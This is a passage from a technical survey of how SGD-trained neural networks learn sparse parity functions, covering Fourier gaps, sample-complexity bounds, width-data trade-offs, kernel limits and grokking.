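The calculation above fails for odd k because, as with the majority of three bits, all coefficients of h with even degree above 0 vanish. Both k − 1 and k + 1 are then even, so the gradient contains no information about S. A bias solves the problem by breaking the symmetry. For example, with n = 7, k = 3 and a bias of −2, the unit is active only when at most two signs are −1. The coefficients then have sizes 5/128 for relevant bits and 3/128 for irrelevant ones.

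### From the gap to the number of examples

The size of the gap follows roughly from Parseval's identity. The function h has C(n, j) coefficients of degree j, all equal in size, and their squares add up to at most 1. Each can therefore be at most 1/√C(n, j), which is of order n^(−j/2) for fixed j. For odd j the coefficients of h come within a constant factor of this limit. The relevant bits have j = k − 1 and the irrelevant ones j = k + 1, so when k is even,

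relevant size ≈ n^(−(k−1)/2), irrelevant size ≈ n^(−(k+1)/2)

up to constants. The irrelevant entries are smaller by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1), so the gap is almost as large as the relevant entries themselves.

A batch only estimates these averages. If every entry has an error below γ/2, the k largest entries of the estimated gradient are exactly those at the positions in S. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given entry misses this target with probability at most 2·exp(−Bγ²/8). Adding up this probability over all n entries shows that

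B = (8/γ²) · ln(2n/δ)

examples suffice for a failure probability of δ. Since 1/γ² is of order n^(k−1), the batch must contain about n^(k−1) examples, times a logarithm. A much smaller batch isn't enough for a single step, because the sampling error of about 1/√B would then be much larger than the gap.

| n = 51 | Relevant entry | Irrelevant entry | Gap γ | Examples for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
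| k = 2 | 0.0561 | 0.0011 | 0.0550 | 24,000 |
| k = 4 | 0.00115 | 0.00007 | 0.00107 | 64 million |

Raising k by 2 multiplies the number of examples by about 2,600, which is close to 51².

If the starting weights are random signs instead of all 1s, only the signs of the coefficients change. No general formula exists for other starting weights, and good lower bounds on the degree k − 1 coefficients are hard to prove. Barak and colleagues therefore computed the coefficients exactly for n = 15 by going through every input. They used a weaker definition of the gap, which guarantees only that one relevant bit stands out. Under this definition, the gap for uniform or Gaussian weights was comparable to that of the majority function in a substantial share of cases.

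The gap also appears with tanh, a smooth activation without the ReLU's sharp corner. Singh and colleagues prove that a tanh unit with a suitable bias and equal weights on s of the inputs has relevant coefficients of order s^(−(k−1)/2) and irrelevant ones of order at most s^(−(k+1)/2). They show how to recover S from noisy gradients but don't prove that SGD itself converges.

### A convergence proof for ReLU networks

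Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained with the hinge loss can both identify S from a gradient and learn to predict the label, which is a separate task.

The first-layer weights start as random signs, with random biases between −1 and 1. The hidden units come in pairs that have the same first-layer weights and bias but opposite output weights. The network's output therefore starts at exactly 0, where the hinge loss has the same gradient as the correlation loss.

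In the first step, a weight decay of 1 erases the old weights, so the new weights are just a multiple of the negative gradient. A unit starts with the same sign on all k relevant positions with probability 2^(1−k). In each pair of twins that starts this way, one unit now has weights close to 1/(2k) on the relevant positions, and its other weights are smaller by a factor of about n, so it responds almost entirely to the sum of the relevant signs.

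A network with about k·2^k units very probably contains k of these useful units with evenly spaced biases, which is enough to form the zigzag function that maps the sum of the relevant signs to their parity. In the proof, the first layer stays fixed after the first step, and SGD trains only the output weights. Training these weights is a convex problem, which SGD is known to solve.

The proof needs batches of about n^k examples, even though n^(k−1) are enough to identify S. It needs more because the errors in the n − k irrelevant weights add up, disturbing a unit's weighted sum by about √n times a single error. Each error must therefore be √n times smaller, which takes n times as many examples.

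The theorem requires an even k and an odd n larger than a constant multiple of k⁴, up to a logarithmic factor. Each starting weight must be +1 or −1, and the learning rates must follow a special schedule. The experiments succeeded under much broader conditions, including odd k, Gaussian weights and batches of one example. For width r and error ε, the paper's main text bounds the number of steps by a multiple of k³r²n/ε², but its appendix gives k³rn²/ε².

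Training one layer at a time isn't always possible. A network with two hidden layers and the activation z² can represent parities of up to four bits. If its first layer trains as though it fed directly into the output, the gradient consists of averages of the label times polynomials of degree at most 2. For k = 3 or 4, these averages are all 0 by orthogonality. But when Barak and colleagues trained all layers together, with hidden layers of only two units and one unit, all ten runs succeeded within 20,000 steps for every n up to 30 that they tried.

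### Why accuracy stays flat and then jumps

The proof for ReLU networks puts all feature learning into one step, so it can't explain the plateau. Barak and colleagues explain it with a simplified PolyNet whose entire training run they can analyze.

The model splits the n inputs into k blocks of m = n/k bits, and S has exactly one position in each block. The network computes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the k sums. Write v_i for the weight on the relevant bit of block i. Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is 0 for every irrelevant weight, and with very small steps the relevant weights follow

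dv_i/dt = the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights

If all weights start at 1, this becomes dv/dt = v^(k−1). For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which grows slowly at first, then ever faster, and becomes infinite at t = 1. The growth speeds up because larger weights produce larger gradients.

Accuracy rises much later than the relevant weights do. In each block, the relevant bit contributes v to the sum, while the other m − 1 bits contribute random noise of size about √m. As long as v is much smaller than √m, the sign of the sum has a correlation of only about 0.8·v/√m with the relevant bit. The prediction is the product of k such signs, so its correlation with the label is the k-th power of that value. For m = 100, k = 4 and v = 2, the correlation is 0.16⁴, or about 0.0007, so accuracy is still only 50.03% after the relevant weights have doubled.

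For m = 100 and k = 4, accuracy first passes 51% when v reaches 5, after 96% of the time it takes v to become infinite. For k = 3, it passes 51% when v reaches 3, after two thirds of the corresponding time. Barak and colleagues prove that, for any k ≥ 3, the fraction of training that comes after the plateau shrinks as m^(1−k/2).

They extend this result to random starting weights if the product of the relevant weights starts positive, which happens half the time. For random-sign starting weights with a positive product, they also prove that SGD succeeds at any batch size, including one. This takes about m^(2k−1) steps and a learning rate that adapts to the weights. The model's task is easier than an ordinary network's because the architecture already places one relevant bit in each block, but m^k candidate sets remain.

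### Progress that the loss doesn't show

If ordinary networks also improve gradually during the plateau, some measurement of their weights should show it. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer training will take. A memoryless random search has no such measure, because its past failures don't help predict when it will succeed.

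The simplest check is to plot the weights. In a unit with a sine activation, the weights on the relevant bits moved steadily away from the others while the loss stayed flat. The loss fell only after the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. With small batches, each weight follows something like a random walk. After t steps, noise moves it by an amount proportional to √t, while a consistent gradient moves it by an amount proportional to t. The largest change therefore eventually exceeds what noise alone would produce. In the experiments, this happened long before the accuracy improved, and the largest change grew differently when the labels were random.

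The random walk also suggests why small batches can work. If the gradient is about γ in size and each batch estimate has an error of about 1/√B, the steady movement overtakes the noise after roughly

t = 1/(Bγ²)

steps. The total number of examples, tB, is then about 1/γ², or n^(k−1), whatever the batch size. But this estimate assumes that the gradient stays close to its initial value, and in practice the gradient changes as the weights move. Barak and colleagues suspect that this is why the exponent worsens on longer inputs. The movement isn't always harmful, though: the Fourier gap of the sine unit grew during training.

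### XOR with about n examples

The convergence proof above treats the layers separately, unlike the usual training procedure. For k = 2, Glasgow (2023) removed this restriction in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The paper proves that ordinary minibatch SGD, training both layers of a ReLU network at the same time with the logistic loss, learns XOR from about n examples, up to a power of log n. Methods with fixed features, such as the neural tangent kernel, need about n² examples.

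Training goes through two phases. In the first, the weights are small and the output is close to 0, so the units hardly influence one another. Glasgow takes the label to be −x₁x₂. Consider a unit with weight vector w and a positive output weight, which starts out equal to the length ‖w‖. The gradient on w₁ contains the average of x₂ over the inputs that activate the unit, counting the other inputs as 0. For typical random weights, this average is about 0.4·w₂/‖w‖. Multiplying by the output weight cancels the length, so early in training

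dw₁/dt ≈ −0.4·w₂ and dw₂/dt ≈ −0.4·w₁

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Subtracting the equations shows that w₁ − w₂ grows exponentially, while adding them shows that w₁ + w₂ shrinks exponentially. The unit thus comes to respond to the difference between x₁ and x₂, which is non-zero exactly when the label is +1. Units with a negative output weight learn the sum instead.

At the start, w₁ − w₂ accounts for only about 1/√n of the weight vector. Exponential growth offsets this factor in time proportional to log n, so the number of steps depends only weakly on n. Each batch needs slightly more than n examples to limit the noise in the other n − 2 weights.

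In the second phase, the units that have found the signal grow faster than the rest. Their larger output weights increase the gradient on their first-layer weights, which in turn increases their output weights. Only a small fraction of units need to find the signal in the first phase, because this feedback amplifies them.

Glasgow calls the result near-optimal among methods that treat all directions of the input space alike, since any such method needs about n examples. Kou and colleagues point out that the guarantee is weak in practice, because it covers a test error of ε only when n is at least exp((1/ε)^C) for some constant C, so the guaranteed error falls very slowly as n grows.

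### Sign SGD for every k

For general k, Kou and colleagues reduced the number of examples to about n^(k−1). Their network uses the activation z^k. Its first-layer weights start as random signs, and its output weights are fixed at random values of ±1. They train it with the correlation loss.

They first construct a network that computes the parity. It has 2^k hidden units, one for every pattern of signs on the k relevant positions, with weight 0 everywhere else. The output weight of each unit is the product of its signs. For k = 2 and S = {1, 2}, the output is

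2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

In general it is k!·2^k times the label.

With the activation z^k, the population gradient is 0 at every irrelevant weight, because the activation's derivative, k·z^(k−1), is a polynomial of degree k − 1 in the inputs and its Walsh coefficients of degree k + 1 are therefore all 0. At a relevant weight, the gradient's size is k! times the product of the sizes of the other k − 1 relevant weights, so it starts at k!.

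Sampling noise hides this difference in small batches. A weighted sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the gradient from one example is about n^((k−1)/2). Averaging over B examples divides the noise by √B. Bringing it below the constant k! takes about n^(k−1) examples, the same rate as for the ReLU.

Each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − η and then adds η times the sign of the downhill direction. If the gradient is smaller than 0.1·k!, the step adds nothing. With a large enough batch, this affects three groups of weights differently:

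- Irrelevant weights have gradients below the threshold, so they shrink by the factor 1 − η at every step.
- In a unit whose output weight equals the product of its relevant signs, the added term exactly offsets the decay, and the relevant weights stay at +1 or −1.
- In the remaining units, the added term has the opposite sign, so the relevant weights shrink even faster.

After about (k + 1)·ln(n)/η steps, the unwanted weights are at most n^(−(k+1)), and the network is close to a scaled copy of the constructed one. The relevant weights did not have to grow, because the random starting signs already included every pattern required for the solution. Training only had to remove the unwanted weights. Each pattern must appear about equally often, which is ensured by a width of a constant times 5^k, up to a factor that depends on the failure probability.

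With a constant learning rate, training takes O(k log n) steps, each with a fresh batch of about n^(k−1) examples, so the total number of examples is still n^(k−1) up to logarithmic factors. This matches the SQ bound of about n^k queries because each example provides n gradient entries per unit.

The proof depends on choices that an ordinary user of neural networks wouldn't make. The activation and the threshold both depend on k, so the experimenter must know k in advance. Sign SGD also treats each coordinate separately, and Kou and colleagues note that it may be less effective if the data come in an unknown rotated coordinate system. Glasgow's result for XOR holds in any rotation. The output weights don't have to stay fixed, though, since Kou and colleagues prove a similar result for output weights trained at a lower learning rate.

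### How the guarantees compare

Kou and colleagues cite two other results that can be compared with these theorems. Matus Telgarsky proved in 2022 that SGD on a ReLU network of width n² learns XOR from about n² examples. In 2023 Taiji Suzuki and colleagues proved that mean-field Langevin dynamics, a noisy training method, learns every k-sparse parity from about n examples, but the network's width and the number of steps are exponential in n. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and treats k and the target accuracy as fixed.

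| Result | Parities | Activation | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky | k = 2 | ReLU | n² | n² | n² |
| Glasgow | k = 2 | ReLU | power of log n | n | power of log n |
| Barak and colleagues, two-layer network | even k | ReLU | 2^Θ(k) | n^(k+1) | n |
| Barak and colleagues, PolyNet with blocks | one relevant bit per block | product of k sums | k sums | n^(2k−1) with batches of 1 | n^(2k−1) |
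| Kou and colleagues | every fixed k | z^k | 2^Θ(k) | n^(k−1) | log n |
| Suzuki and colleagues | every fixed k | variant of tanh | exponential in n | n | exponential in n |

For the two-layer network of Barak and colleagues, the table uses the step count in the main text, as Kou and colleagues do. The step count in the appendix would give n^(k+2) examples.

### Results since 2025

Recent work has mostly extended the analysis of XOR. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) covers a harder version with Gaussian inputs, which can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the two labels.

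*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) keeps Glasgow's network, loss and training method but adds a misleading third bit, which agrees with the XOR label except with a small probability λ. This bit is a problem because its gradient entry at the start of training is about (1 − 2λ)/2 times the output weight, whatever n is, while the entries for the two XOR bits are only about 0.4/√n times the output weight. For n = 100 and λ = 0.1, these multiples are 0.4 and 0.04.

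SGD therefore learns the third bit first. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, their gradients become small, and the XOR feature hardly grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log n, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the third bit agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't. This happens even with enough examples to learn XOR on its own. For constant λ, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too, without forgetting the third bit.

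For larger k, theory still lags behind the experiments. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) matches an SQ lower bound, but only for functions of a single weighted sum and with a modified training method. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* trains ReLU networks on parities with n = 100 and k = 3 in batches of 32, far smaller than n^(k−1) = 10,000. None of the theorems above proves that ordinary SGD learns a parity of three or more bits when the network has ReLU units, both layers train together and the batches are this small.

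## Can a wider network or longer training replace data?

Most guarantees for ordinary networks assume fresh examples at every step. In practice, an experimenter often has a fixed set of examples but can choose the network's size and training time. Since 21 examples are enough to identify a 3-sparse parity on 50 bits, extra units or steps could in principle make up for a great deal of missing data. On sparse parity they do so to a considerable extent, as long as the hidden layer can change during training.

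### One bound for four resources

Edelman and colleagues turn the SQ argument into a single inequality. Take a model with P parameters, train it for T steps, and let every entry of every gradient have an error of up to τ, chosen in the least helpful way. If

P·T / (τ²·δ) ≤ ½ · C(n,k)

then there is a k-sparse parity for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the first T steps don't depend on the target at all.

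P counts parameters, each of which supplies one query per step. A two-layer network of width r has about n·r of them in its first layer. The tolerance τ stands for data, since it corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The last quantity, δ, is roughly the chance of success, so a learner that only needs to succeed in one run out of a thousand can manage with a thousandth of the other resources. Writing m for the number of examples, the condition for escaping the bound is roughly

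P · T · m > ½ · δ · C(n,k)

The proof adds up the squares of the target-dependent parts of all P·T gradient entries. By Parseval's identity, each square averages at most 1/C(n,k) over the possible sets S, so the total averages at most P·T/C(n,k). If this bound is small compared with δτ², then for some parity, the target-dependent part of every entry is very probably within the error allowance.

The bound also covers repeated training on one fixed set of examples. As long as the gradients carry no information about S, the weights follow a path that doesn't depend on the target or the sample, so reusing the same m examples to estimate every gradient on that path doesn't make the estimates worse.

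A learner can rely almost entirely on one resource. It can test every set of k variables in sequence, using about n^k steps but few examples, or test them all at once with about n^k parallel queries. It can also test a single random set, which gives a success probability δ of 1/C(n,k). Or it can combine resources, for example by using about n^(k/2) parameters and n^(k/2) examples.

The bound is too weak to predict when a real run will succeed. For n = 300 and k = 4, there are about 331 million candidate sets. A network with 10 hidden units has 3,000 first-layer weights, and if it trains on 1,000 examples, the bound stops applying after 56 steps, even for δ = 1. The inequality also omits the information-theoretic minimum from the counting argument. In this case, no network can reliably identify S from fewer than 29 labels, however wide it is or however long it trains.

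### Hidden units as parallel guesses

Edelman and colleagues show that a two-layer ReLU network can make a similar trade, though it isn't much like an algorithm that tests sets in parallel. In their result, each hidden unit starts with only s non-zero weights, all equal to 1, at random positions.

A unit is lucky if its s positions include all k relevant ones, which happens with probability about (s/n)^k. Its gradient is then the same as if the input had only s bits. The Fourier gap between relevant and irrelevant weights therefore shrinks with s instead of n, and detecting it takes about s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1).

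Units that miss a relevant position do little harm. If a unit misses two or more, its population gradient is 0, because each entry is the average of a product that still contains a relevant sign the unit doesn't read. If it misses exactly one, only the weight at that position has a non-zero gradient. As in the proof by Barak and colleagues, the first step erases the old weights, and negative biases then keep these units switched off.

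For n = 51 and k = 4, the formula from the previous section gave 64 million examples for identifying S from the gradient of one dense unit. The next table applies it to sparse units, with a 99% chance that at least one unit is lucky and a 99% chance that every gradient entry is accurate enough.

| Non-zero weights s | Lucky units | Units needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | all | 1 | 64 million |
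| 31 | 1 in 8 | 35 | 21 million |
| 21 | 1 in 42 | 190 | 7.9 million |
| 11 | 1 in 757 | 3,500 | 2.3 million |

Reducing the number of non-zero weights, s, from 51 to 11 cuts the data needed by a factor of 28 but raises the width needed by a factor of 3,500. The width increases much more than the data decreases because width grows with the k-th power of n/s, while data falls only with the (k − 1)-th power of s.

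The table covers only the detection of S in one step. For a complete training run, Edelman and colleagues prove that, for even k and odd s, gradient descent on a fixed sample reaches error ε with

width ≈ (n/s)^k and m ≈ (s/k)^(k−1) · n² · log n

up to constants that depend on k, provided s is at least a constant divided by ε². If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width doesn't depend on n and the data grows as n^(k+1), as in the proof by Barak and colleagues. If s is constant, the width grows as n^k and the data only as n² log n. The factor n² comes from small errors in many irrelevant weights. Edelman and colleagues note that setting small gradient entries to 0 would remove it, leaving a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with n.

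Units with fewer than k non-zero weights can also help if those weights are on relevant positions. For example, let k = 4 and s = 2, and let a unit have weight 1 on two relevant positions and a tiny positive weight everywhere else. If the signs at those two positions agree, they alone determine whether the unit is active, but if they differ, they cancel and the tiny weights determine it. The product of two differing signs is always −1, so the label is then minus the product of the other two relevant signs, which reduces the 4-sparse parity to a 2-sparse one. For n = 50, about one unit in 204 starts with two relevant positions, and the number of examples needed falls from the order of n³ to the order of n.

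For this second kind of start, the proof covers a single gradient step with even k and s, and shows only that a good subnetwork exists afterwards. It doesn't show that further training would pick out that subnetwork. Edelman and colleagues conjecture that it would, and say the difficulty is proving that weight decay removes the large irrelevant weights without destroying the useful units.

### A grid of dataset sizes and widths

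Edelman and colleagues then did about 200,000 training runs with ordinary SGD. They varied n from 50 to 300 in steps of 50, k between 3 and 4, width from 10 to 100,000, and dataset size from 100 to a million examples, and included online runs for comparison. They ran each combination 50 times with the standard dense starting weights and 50 times with two non-zero weights per unit. The batch size was 32, and a run counted as a success if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

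Wide networks learned from far fewer than n^k examples. For some dataset sizes, widening the network alone raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Widening almost never lowered the success rate, and the few small drops were within sampling error. For n = 100 and k = 4 with 2,000 examples, for instance, the rate fell from 98% to 96%. Both rates are high for so little data, since the single-gradient estimate of n^(k−1) would be a million examples.

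Repetition probably explains part of this difference. A full run processes 3.2 million examples, so it goes through a set of 2,000 about 1,600 times. The total processed is comparable to the estimate, although the set itself is 500 times smaller than the estimate. Edelman and colleagues observed this exchange of data for training time near the smallest workable dataset sizes, where training took many more steps and test accuracy often rose long after training accuracy.

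The sparse start also helped, especially for large n, where the dense start no longer worked. Two non-zero weights per unit worked best at large widths, and Edelman and colleagues don't fully understand why. The proofs apply to even k and special training schedules, so they explain these results only by analogy. The grid is also too coarse to show how the smallest workable dataset scales with n, k and the width.

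More data didn't always help. In some rows of the grid, networks succeeded at one dataset size, failed at a larger one and succeeded again at a still larger one. The sizes where this happened depended on the weight decay. Edelman and colleagues don't explain the effect, which weakened with sparse initialization and disappeared in wider networks.

A smaller experiment tested whether a wide network's success depends mainly on a few units that happen to start with favorable weights. Edelman and colleagues trained a network of width 100 online on a 5-sparse parity with n = 50, kept only the five units with the largest final weights, and reset those units to their starting values. This five-unit network learned quickly when trained again on different random batches, while most networks of the same size with newly drawn starting weights did not.

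This is consistent with the finding of Barak and colleagues that SGD doesn't search at random and that extra width eventually stops reducing the training time. The randomness here is in the starting weights. Each unit then follows its own gradient, and some units start with a stronger signal than others. Once a network is wide enough to contain units with a strong signal, widening it further does little to shorten training.

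### Why width doesn't help with fixed features

A wider network or longer training can make up for having less data only if the hidden units change in response to the data. With some choices of starting weights and output scale, a very wide network fits its training labels while its hidden weights hardly change. Its output is then approximately a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, and training behaves like a kernel method that uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) instead of learned features. Edelman and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kamath, Montasser and Srebro that no fixed kernel can reach a low square error on k-sparse parities with fewer than about n^k examples.

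The reason takes only a few lines. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method trained on m examples outputs

f(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + … + a_m K(x_m, x)

The labels affect only the coefficients a₁ to a_m. The m functions K(x_i, x) depend on the kernel and the inputs, neither of which contains information about S. So the learned function must lie in an m-dimensional space that doesn't depend on the labels.

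Bessel's inequality limits the total squared correlation with the parities to 1 for a single function of length 1, and to m for an m-dimensional space. Spread over C(n,k) candidate targets, this gives

average square error ≥ 1 − m / C(n,k)

For n = 50 and k = 3, a kernel method trained on 1,000 examples has an average error of at least 0.95, compared with 1 for always outputting 0. It needs at least 9,800 examples to reach an average error of 0.5.

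This inequality doesn't depend on the network's width. A wider network has a different kernel and therefore a different set of m functions, but still only m of them. By the same argument, a method with r fixed features has an average error of at least 1 − r/C(n,k), however many examples it is trained on. Adding random features can help while there are fewer features than examples, but after that the number of examples is the limit. Longer training can't overcome this limit, because it only adjusts the coefficients.

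For k = 2, the kernel bound is of order n², which matches the gap between fixed features and Glasgow's result for XOR. The bound is on square error and doesn't directly limit accuracy, because a predictor can have the right sign on most inputs and still have a square error close to 1.

### Counting different units instead of all units

If hidden units act as guesses, a thousand copies of the same unit help no more than one. Singh and colleagues formalized this in an October 2026 paper by defining a hidden layer's effective width as the smallest number of dimensions in which linear combinations can approximate every unit's output to within a chosen resolution. A thousand identical units have an effective width of 1.

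With this measure they can calculate how varied the starting units must be for at least one gradient entry to reveal an unknown parity.

Training can be modeled as a series of requests for the gradient, where each reported entry may be wrong by up to τ. The learner can use any update rule that leaves the hidden layer unchanged when all the reported entries are 0. If no entry of the initial gradients exceeds τ in absolute value, every entry can be reported as 0. The hidden layer then doesn't change, so the reported entries can stay at 0 forever and the learner never makes progress.

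The lower bound then follows from counting dimensions. If the units' outputs lie close to a space of R dimensions, the functions that determine the gradient entries lie close to a space of about n²·R dimensions. Each dimension can make at most about 1/τ² parities visible. For nearly all of the roughly n^k candidates to be visible, R must therefore be at least of order

n^(k−2) · τ²

For fixed precision and k above 2, the requirement grows with n, even though representing the answer takes a constant number of units.

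Parity allows a tighter lower bound. Flipping the sign of a weight has the same effect as flipping the sign of one input coordinate in every example. This changes the parity at most by a factor of −1, so the size of each gradient entry stays the same. Singh and colleagues therefore replace every weight by its absolute value before measuring the effective width, which reduces the factor n² to n and raises the lower bound to about n^(k−1)·τ².

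A construction comes within a logarithmic factor of this. It uses about (n/s)^(k−1) · log n tanh units, each reading a pool of s inputs with equal weights, so that every set of k − 1 positions lies inside at least one pool. If a pool contains all the relevant positions except one, the gradient on the missing position is large enough to identify it. The learner only has to find S, which it does by comparing the gradients with a threshold, unlike ordinary training. The sparse networks of Edelman and colleagues must also compute the parity, so they need units that cover all k positions.

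If the gradient error comes from averaging N fresh examples, τ² is about 1/N, and the two bounds combine into

N · R ≈ n^(k−1)

up to logarithms and constants that depend on k. For n = 100 and k = 3 the product is of order 10,000. Ignoring constants, a layer with an effective width of 10 would need about 1,000 examples, and one with an effective width of 100 would need about 100.

This formula requires more assumptions than the lower bound. It assumes that the starting weights are all non-negative and that the hidden layer stays fixed while the learner averages its gradients. For weights of both signs, Singh and colleagues have proved only the weaker bound of n^(k−2)·τ², because carefully arranged cancellations might let a layer with a smaller effective width suffice. They conjecture that typical training doesn't find such arrangements.

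Their experiments are small. For k = 3 and n = 5, 7, 9 and 11, they added up the estimated effective width over all training steps until the network reached a given accuracy. Divided by n², the totals for the four input lengths roughly matched, as the theory predicts. But n² grows less than fivefold over this range, and the method gives only an upper estimate of the effective width. The width at any one moment depended strongly on the size of the starting weights, and some successful networks never went through a noticeably more varied stage.

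For n = 10 and k = 3, networks with a higher average effective width fitted the training set in fewer steps, roughly following the predicted inverse relation. They also reached good test accuracy sooner, but only up to a certain effective width. Beyond that, further increases still sped up fitting of the training set but delayed good test accuracy. Runs with strong weight decay were the least affected.

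Singh and colleagues connect this to a threshold where the effective width R about equals the number of examples N. When R is well below N, the starting features can fit arbitrary labels only with enormous output weights. When R exceeds N, the output layer may be able to fit the labels easily. They suggest that this easy fit removes the error signal that would otherwise train the hidden layer.

Edelman and colleagues found that widening the network did almost no harm, but they measured width by the number of hidden units and tried only two kinds of starting weights and one weight decay. Singh and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights and the weight decay, and measured how diverse the units were. Both results can hold because a network can have many more units without becoming proportionally more diverse.

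### Two solutions inside one network

An output layer that fits the training set before the hidden layer has found S is the usual starting point for grokking.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied networks during this process on sparse parity. Before test accuracy rose, a dense subnetwork of many units determined the predictions and generalized poorly. Then the weights of a few units grew rapidly while those of the others slowly decayed. These few units formed a sparse subnetwork, largely separate from the dense one, that then determined the predictions.

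Weight decay plausibly explains the change from memorizing the sample to computing the parity. With the hinge loss, an example stops contributing to the gradient once the network classifies it correctly by a large enough margin. When this is true of every training example, only weight decay still changes the weights, and it shrinks them until some examples produce a gradient again. Units that compute the parity increase the margin on every example, so they restore more of the lost margin for a given increase in weight than units that fit accidents of the sample. Memorizing more examples also takes more units or larger weights, whereas a network of fixed size and fixed weights can represent the parity for any number of examples. This fits the results of Edelman and colleagues, whose grid of experiments showed long delays when data was barely sufficient.

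The account leaves open whether the useful units appear suddenly or develop during the plateau. Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a change from "lazy" training, in which the features barely change, to "rich" training, in which they adapt. Interpreted strictly, this proposal implies that the hidden layer should hardly improve until test accuracy starts to rise.

*Two Speeds of Learning* tests this by measuring the last layer separately from the layers before it. It uses sparse parity with n = 40 and k = 3, along with two algebraic tasks common in grokking research. To measure the representation, it projects the hidden layer's outputs onto random directions and finds how many directions are needed for a linear rule to have an even chance of separating the labels. A smaller number indicates a better representation.

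This number fell throughout training. Across the tasks and architectures, about 20–80% of the total decrease on training inputs, and 5–50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. So the representation was improving during the plateau, in line with the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found in online training. But the evidence against the lazy-to-rich account is weaker in settings at the low end of the test-input range, where the early decrease is close to what that account predicts.

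By contrast, before grokking, the hidden features gave the last layer's updates a direction that matched the labels much better on training inputs than on test inputs. This gap was usually largest after training accuracy reached 100% and before test accuracy began to rise, and then it faded. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. On this account, the delay arises because the last layer adapts to the training set faster than the hidden layer learns features that work on new strings.

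### Shortening or removing the delay

If the useful changes are merely slow, speeding them up should shorten the plateau. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* does this by changing the hidden layer's gradient, a matrix G with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. Its singular value decomposition writes G as a sum of simple patterns,

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each u is a direction across the hidden units, each v is a direction across the inputs, and the singular value s_j sets how strongly the pattern changes the weights. Ordinary gradient descent moves quickly along patterns with large singular values and slowly along the rest. The modified method keeps the patterns but sets all the non-zero singular values to 1.

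A linear model with two features shows how a difference in variance can delay generalization. If one feature has variance 1 and the other has variance ε, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error along the weaker feature by 1 − ηε. For η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, halving that error takes about 690 steps. Rescaling the gradient to remove the difference in variance changes the factor to 1 − η, and halving the error then takes about 7 steps. In this model, the weaker feature distinguishes a rule that fits only the training set from one that also works on the test set, so learning that feature slowly delays good test performance.

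The method was also fast on sparse parity, generalizing within a few epochs (passes through the training set) on all three test problems, from n = 400 with k = 2 to n = 50 with k = 4. Plain SGD went through a long plateau on the same problems. The theory covers only the linear model, and the rescaling there is somewhat stronger than the one used for networks, so there is no proof yet that the method needs fewer steps on parity. The decomposition also makes each step take more computation, though an approximate version works and the experimenter can return to plain SGD once test accuracy has risen.

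In November 2026, *Grokking Can Be Steered* reported networks that learned a parity with n = 20 and k = 3 and generalized without delay. The delay was long in the experiments with n = 40, which used a function of the same form. The smaller n may be part of the reason. The estimate n^(k−1) is 400 for n = 20 and 1,600 for n = 40, so the hidden layer can detect the relevant bits with less data or training when n = 20.

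These runs show that networks trained on a fixed set of sparse-parity examples do not always grok. Under uniform inputs, a network must find all k relevant positions, and finding only some of them does not improve its accuracy. This search can keep accuracy flat even in online training, where the network has no fixed set to memorize. Grokking also requires the network to fit its training labels before the search ends, which depends on the amount of data, the starting weights, the weight decay and the optimizer. Researchers studying grokking often choose these settings to delay generalization. *Two Speeds of Learning* describes a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits that disappeared with standard starting weights and the full training set. A method that shortens the delay on parity has therefore been compared with a baseline set up to generalize slowly.

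## Which changes to the training data make parity easy to learn?

The estimate that learning a k-sparse parity takes about n^(k−1) examples assumes that the inputs are uniform and independent and that each has a single label. An experimenter can relax any of these conditions. Biased inputs make single bits informative about the label, inputs that change one bit at a time show which bits affect it, and labels for parts of the product split one hard search into many easy ones. Some of these changes make even dense parities learnable in polynomial time.

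### Biased bits

Recall that single bits become informative about the label when the signs are independent but have mean μ instead of 0. Subtracting the product of the means from the inner product gives the covariance of the label with a relevant bit:

Cov(χ_S, x_i) = μ^(k−1) − μ^k · μ = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²)

For an irrelevant bit the covariance is 0.

When μ = 0.5 and k = 3, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for each of the three relevant bits and 0 for all the others. An estimate of the covariance from 1,000 examples is typically off by about 0.03, so a learner can find the relevant bits by checking each bit separately. The number of examples needed grows only like log n, where n is the input length.

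The cost now depends mainly on k and on the strength of the bias. The table gives the covariance for a relevant bit.

| k | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.375 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.188 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.047 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 10^(−9) | 0.0015 | 0.074 |

The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of the covariance, so for k = 10 a slight bias is useless but a strong one works well. The covariance is largest when μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), and at that bias it shrinks only like 1/k as k grows. The k relevant positions then contain an average of about 0.5 entries equal to −1, so a single −1 often decides the label.

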